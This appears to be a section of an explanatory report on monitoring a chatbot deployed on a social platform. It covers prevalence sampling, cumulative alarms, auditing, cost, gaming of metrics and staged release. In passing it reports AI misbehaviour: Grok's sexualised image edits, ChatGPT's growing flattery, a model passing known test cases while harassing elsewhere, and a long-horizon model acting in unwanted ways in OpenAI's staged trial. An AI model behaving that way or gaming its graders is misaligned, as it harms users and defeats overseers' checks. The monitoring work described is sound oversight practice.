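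The employee then needs permission to act. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists possible responses to an alarm, including human review, a fallback and the suspension of a feature. Here the employee can restore the previous prompt in minutes. For a faster or more serious harm, such as Grok's image edits, the platform could let software pause the feature while a person reads some examples. A mistaken pause would leave users without a photo editor for only an hour, which is a minor harm compared with thousands of sexualised pictures. People should still decide on penalties against users.

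Tightening a filter to fix a problem may make the chatbot refuse harmless requests, so the company should also sample refusals. Meta now publishes a measure of over-enforcement. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives an average enforcement precision of about 91 percent on Facebook in the first half of 2026, which suggests that roughly one action in 11 was a mistake.

Finally, the company adds the hostile threads to its tests and runs them on any future prompt or model before release. It should keep some of the threads away from the people who train the model, or the model may learn to pass those particular cases and still harass people elsewhere.

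### Counting views instead of replies

The daily count ignores how many people see each reply. Social media companies deal with this by measuring *view-weighted prevalence*, the share of views that went to harmful content. If item *j* has *C*ⱼ views, and *Y*ⱼ is 1 when the item breaks a rule and 0 when it doesn't, the prevalence is

Σ *C*ⱼ*Y*ⱼ / Σ *C*ⱼ.

Suppose ten of 1,000 replies are harassing. Nine of them get one view each, but the tenth starts an argument and gets 10,000. The 990 harmless replies get ten views each. The harassing replies make up 1 percent of all replies but receive just over half the views.

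Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains how the company samples views on Facebook and Instagram and labels what people saw. In the second quarter of 2026, seven to eight of every 10,000 views on Facebook were of adult nudity or sexual activity. For very rare violations, Meta gives only an upper limit, since even a large sample may contain too few cases to measure.

YouTube's equivalent is the Violative View Rate, which was 0.18 percent in early 2021, with a margin of 0.01 percentage points. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), a review that Google commissioned and paid for, describes the method. YouTube samples thousands of views a day from five groups, four with different levels of predicted risk and one for videos without a risk score, and people judge the videos. Each day YouTube adjusts how many views it takes from each group, based on the previous 90 days. It calculates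 the result 14 days after the quarter ends, so that reviewers have time to correct mistakes. That wait is reasonable for a published statistic, but an alarm would need a provisional figure the same day.

The rate can change even if the videos stay the same. Google's *Transparency Report* says it will rise if YouTube's rules expand to cover new types of content. According to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, stricter rules on online gambling caused a slight increase in 2025. Real-world events can also cause a rise, and Meta cites them to explain an increase in violent and graphic content on Facebook and Instagram in the first half of 2026. A chatbot that replies to posts about a war would probably show a similar rise without any change to the product.

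Meta's measure is based on the assumption that harm grows in proportion to views. That is reasonable for a false voting deadline, but not for a sexualised picture of a schoolgirl, which may do most of its damage among the 30 people in her class. Meta also leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct, where a reply may have only one reader. The imagined platform therefore needs both the share of replies and the share of views, and for the most serious harms it should also count the people affected.

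### Seven signals

Prevalence figures cover only harms that somebody has defined, so the platform needs other signals too.

| Signal | What it can detect | Speed | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful replies | A change in how often the chatbot causes a known harm | Hours to days | Harms that nobody has defined, and very rare ones |
| Share of harmful views | Harm that the feed spreads | About a day, as views build up | Severe harm with a small audience |
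| Sudden growth in similar requests | New uses, imitation and coordinated campaigns | Minutes to hours | Abuse that is already steady |
| User reports | Harm that people see and object to | Hours to days | Users who like the harmful reply or have given up reporting |
| Complaints elsewhere | Unexpected harms, including to people who don't use the chatbot | Days | Private harm, and distortion by news coverage |
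| Wellbeing surveys | Slow effects, such as dependence | Months | Causes, and people who don't answer |
| Repeated test questions | Changes in the chatbot's answers | Minutes to hours after a change | Questions not on the list, and the number of users affected |

Growth in similar requests is probably the best early signal for a new feature. Software can group requests by meaning, as Clio does, and list the groups that have grown fastest since the day before. The list doesn't show whether a group is harmful. Requests about a football final and requests to undress strangers in images would both appear on it, and a person would need about a minute to tell them apart.

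User reports are easy to collect, but they can't replace a random sample. Dobi and colleagues found that prevalence at Pinterest correlated only weakly with the reports the company had confirmed. They point out that some users don't report harmful content because they went looking for it. Changes to the report button can also affect how many reports users file, so the change log should record them.

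Surveys are the only signal in the table that comes from asking people how they feel. If 10,000 randomly chosen users answered each month, the platform could detect a rise from 5 to 6 percent in the share who say that the chatbot has left them feeling worse. But representative answers are hard to get. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which reports comments from three workshops held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes one participant's warning that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. If the same kind of unhappy user answers every time, the survey may still show a trend, but it would greatly overstate the share of users who feel worse.

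### Setting the alarm

An alarm that goes off too easily wastes people's time, and one that is too strict leaves the harm running. With a baseline of ten harmful replies in the random sample of 100,000, the chance of finding exactly *k* on a given day is

*e*⁻¹⁰ × 10ᵏ / *k*!

provided the replies are independent of one another. Adding up the chances for 20 or more gives 0.35 percent. If the platform sets its alarm at 20, it will therefore have a false alarm about once every 290 days. But it has to watch for more than harassment. With 50 independent categories and the same baseline in each, it gets a false alarm about every six days.

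When harassment doubles, the sample contains 20 cases on average, and the alarm goes off on 53 percent of days. The average delay is about two days, during which the chatbot writes roughly 20,000 more harassing replies than usual. With a yearly review, the average delay is six months, because the fault can begin at any time between two reviews. By then, the chatbot would have written about 1.8 million extra harassing replies.

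A single-day alarm is much worse at detecting smaller changes. If the count rises from ten to 13, most days still look normal, and the platform would wait 23 days on average. A *cumulative* test, often called a CUSUM, works better because it remembers the previous days. Each day it adds the new count to a running total and subtracts an allowance. If *x* is the day's count and the allowance is 12, the new total is

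*S*(today) = max(0, *S*(yesterday) + *x* − 12).

The total never falls below zero, so a month of low counts can't offset a later week of high ones. Suppose the alarm threshold is 13 and the counts on five days are 14, 15, 13, 16 and 17. The total goes from 2 to 5, 6, 10 and 15, setting off the alarm on the fifth day even though no daily count reached 20. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* recommends an allowance halfway between the normal level and the level to be detected quickly, so 12 suits a rise from 10 to 14.

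| Average harmful replies in the daily sample | Average wait, alarm at 20 in one day | Average wait, cumulative alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no change, so a false alarm) | 290 days | About 480 days |
| 13 | 23 days | About 11 days |
| 15 | 8 days | About 5 days |
| 20 | 2 days | About 2 days |

The cumulative test detects small rises about twice as fast and causes fewer false alarms. In a comparison by JMP, a maker of statistics software, a shift of one standard deviation in measurements that follow a bell curve took 44 samples to detect with a single-value limit and about 10 with a cumulative chart. On the imagined platform, a shift of that size would be a rise to about 13.

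The cumulative test also works better for 50 categories. If the platform raises the cumulative limit from 13 to 20, false alarms across all 50 fall to about one every four months, and the platform still detects a doubling in about three days. If it instead raises the single-day limit from 20 to 23, false alarms come about every ten weeks, and a doubling takes nearly four days to detect.

False alarms would be more frequent than calculated, because the calculation allows only for chance variation in the sample. At Pinterest, day-to-day changes in many categories come less from sampling than from grading decisions and shifts in what people post about. The categories also aren't independent, so a war could set off the alarms for hate, threats and graphic violence on the same day. Xie argues that alarms for language models should allow for such dependence, since each interaction can influence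 the next. The platform could run its alarms on a year of old data, count how often they would have gone off, and adjust the limits.

A cumulative test on daily counts is still too slow for something like Grok's image surge, so the platform also needs an hourly alarm. One hour's share of the sample is about 4,200 replies, which normally contain less than one harmful case on average. An alarm set at five cases in an hour would go off by chance about once every 18 months in a given category. A twentyfold rise in harmful cases would very probably trigger it within the first full hour.

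The platform also has to decide what counts as normal. A baseline taken only from the previous week would miss a gradual decline, such as ChatGPT becoming more flattering, while one that never changes soon goes out of date as people find new uses for the chatbot. The platform can compare each day with both the past month and a fixed reference period. For the worst harms, it also needs a fixed limit, as X did for Grok's images.

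### Who runs the system and who sees the results

Experts haven't agreed on who should do the monitoring. NIST's workshops drew more than 250 participants from companies, universities, civil society and the US government, and Rao and colleagues list "Who should do monitoring?" among the open questions. One participant asked who could act if monitoring found anything. Another asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" A sensible answer is to match the interval to the harm by checking the live prompt every minute, estimating prevalence every day and running a survey every month.

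The company has to run the system, because it has the replies and only it can restore a prompt within minutes. The people who measure harm shouldn't report to people whose bonuses depend on the chatbot's growth. If the platform licenses its model from another company, the two need to agree in advance who investigates a fault. Pratt and Tanjaya found that a lack of agreed responsibilities leads to "finger-pointing". They think the company that runs an application is well placed to collect data on its use, while the model's developer may be better at combining data from many applications.

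An independent auditor should check the company's figures, preferably by regrading a random set of replies. Similar figures have been audited before. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) contains an auditor's opinion that the company's statement about its enforcement figures for late 2021 was fair "in all material respects". In a narrower review of YouTube, Barnett judged the method sound, but he didn't have the underlying data or evaluate the quality of the reviewers' decisions. An auditor could also test the alarm by secretly adding 20 known cases of harassment to a day's sample and timing the response.

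Regulators need less detail. Stein and colleagues want governments to take the lead in linking data on the use of AI models to data on harm. They suggest requesting figures such as total use, use by region and the purposes of requests. On a social platform, a regulator should also ask how many people saw the chatbot's replies. If eating-disorder clinics in one region reported more patients, the regulator could check whether the chatbot had been giving more dieting advice there. An increase wouldn't prove that the chatbot was responsible, but it would help investigators decide what to examine.

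Companies could provide such figures voluntarily. Stein and colleagues consider this lighter and more flexible than a legal duty, but the companies with the worst results have the most reason to refuse. The researchers cite the UK's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require businesses to answer surveys, as a model for a compulsory system. They also warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. A regulator could choose the platform's auditor and bill the company.

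Reporting duties can lead companies to publish data less often. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta announced that from 2026 it would publish its enforcement report twice a year instead of every quarter, to match the timing of its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act. The new reports still break the data down by quarter, but the public has to wait longer for some of it. A regulator that wants monthly figures should therefore ask for them explicitly.

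Researchers could get totals, error rates and the change log, as well as legal protection for running their own tests. According to one of NIST's participants, outside evaluations are often "one-off events", so researchers would also need funding that lasts for years. Some details, such as the platform's exact alarm limits, should go only to the auditor and the regulator, because a spammer who knew the limits could keep each campaign just below them.

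### Cost, false alarms and gaming

Several participants in NIST's workshops complained about the cost of monitoring. According to one comment, either monitoring has to become "cheap enough to be practical" or companies have to be willing to pay more for it. Grading probably isn't the main obstacle for a large platform. Anthropic ran Clio on 100,000 conversations for about $49. If grading 100,000 replies for one harm costs roughly the same, doing so every day for 50 harms would cost about $890,000 a year. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling with a language model costs Pinterest about 95 percent less than human review. The reviewers, the engineers and a team on duty at all hours would cost the imagined platform several times as much as the grading, but that is still a small expense for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

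The objection is stronger for small companies, because the precision of an estimate depends on sample size and hardly at all on the size of the service. A chatbot with a thousandth of the larger platform's traffic would have to grade every reply to make its daily estimate as precise. It would do better to track five serious harms instead of 50 and to combine its results over a week or a month.

False alarms matter mainly because people who get too many of them stop responding to alarms. Suppose the platform has 12 real faults a year and detects them all. With 50 single-day alarms set at 20, it also gets about 63 false alarms, so about five alarms out of six are false. An employee who has checked ten false alarms in a row may well ignore the next alarm. With the stricter cumulative test, the platform gets about three false alarms a year, and about four alarms out of five are real. This test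 takes about one extra day to detect a doubling, which is acceptable for harassment. For sexualised pictures of children, the platform should set a lower limit and accept more false alarms.

The objection about gaming is harder to answer. Participants in NIST's workshops raised Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being useful once people are under pressure to improve it. Managers whose bonuses depend on the harassment figure can lower it by training the chatbot on the grader used to measure it, or by deciding that sarcasm no longer counts. A related problem is the *streetlight effect*, the habit of looking where data is easiest to find. The platform could spend years reducing rude replies, which are easy to count, and learn nothing about users who have stopped talking to their friends.

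Separating the measurements from the targets makes them harder to game. Pinterest doesn't use the labels from its measurement system to take down posts, and the grader is separate from the models that enforce its rules. An auditor can use a different grader and secret test questions, and the company can publish every change to a definition along with the old figure. Gaming several signals at once is also difficult. A manager who redefines harassment can lower the prevalence figure, but that won't change user reports, complaints or survey results. If the company's leaders want the figures to be wrong, though, only outsiders with access to the data can do much about it.

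### Releasing a feature in stages

Monitoring usually detects harm only after it has reached someone. A company can release a change in stages, perhaps to 1 percent of users, then 10 percent, then everyone, so that any harm reaches fewer people before the company detects it.

Staged release works well with sampling because limiting the audience doesn't have to slow detection. Suppose the platform tries the new prompt on 1 percent of its traffic, or 1 million replies a day, and still grades 100,000 of them. It detects the doubling of harassment in about two days, as before. In that time, the chatbot writes about 400 harassing replies under the new prompt, compared with 200 for the same traffic under the old prompt and 40,000 if the new prompt had been fully released.

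The platform can also compare these users with everyone else on the same days, so that a war or an election affects both groups. If it grades 100,000 replies a day from each group, after three days it will find about 60 harassing replies with the new prompt and 30 with the old one. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the staged approach the company used that year for a model that can work on a task by itself for very long periods. OpenAI first gave some of its own staff access and monitored the model, which behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, built new tests from these failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions rather than one at a time. When OpenAI replayed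 some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged those they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. A platform could follow the same steps, although this model wasn't part of a social network and employees are easier to supervise than the public.

A small first stage might make a photo editor look safer than it is. Users learned to undress strangers with Grok partly by seeing other people's results. If the platform picks 1 percent of users at random, someone with 200 friends there has only about two who can use the new tool, so a trend has little chance to start. Releasing the editor to everyone in one small country would show much better whether people copy one another, although users elsewhere may behave differently. The first stage should also last more than a few days, so that people have time to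 get bored with the intended uses and try others.

Some harms are also too serious to discover this way. If a photo editor will undress a child on request, the platform should find out from a tester before anyone outside the company can use the editor. A fault that occurs once in 10 million replies would appear about once every ten days in a 1 percent trial, and the graders would probably miss it because they read only one reply in ten. To catch such faults, the platform would have to rely on its filters and user reports, and keep monitoring after the full release.
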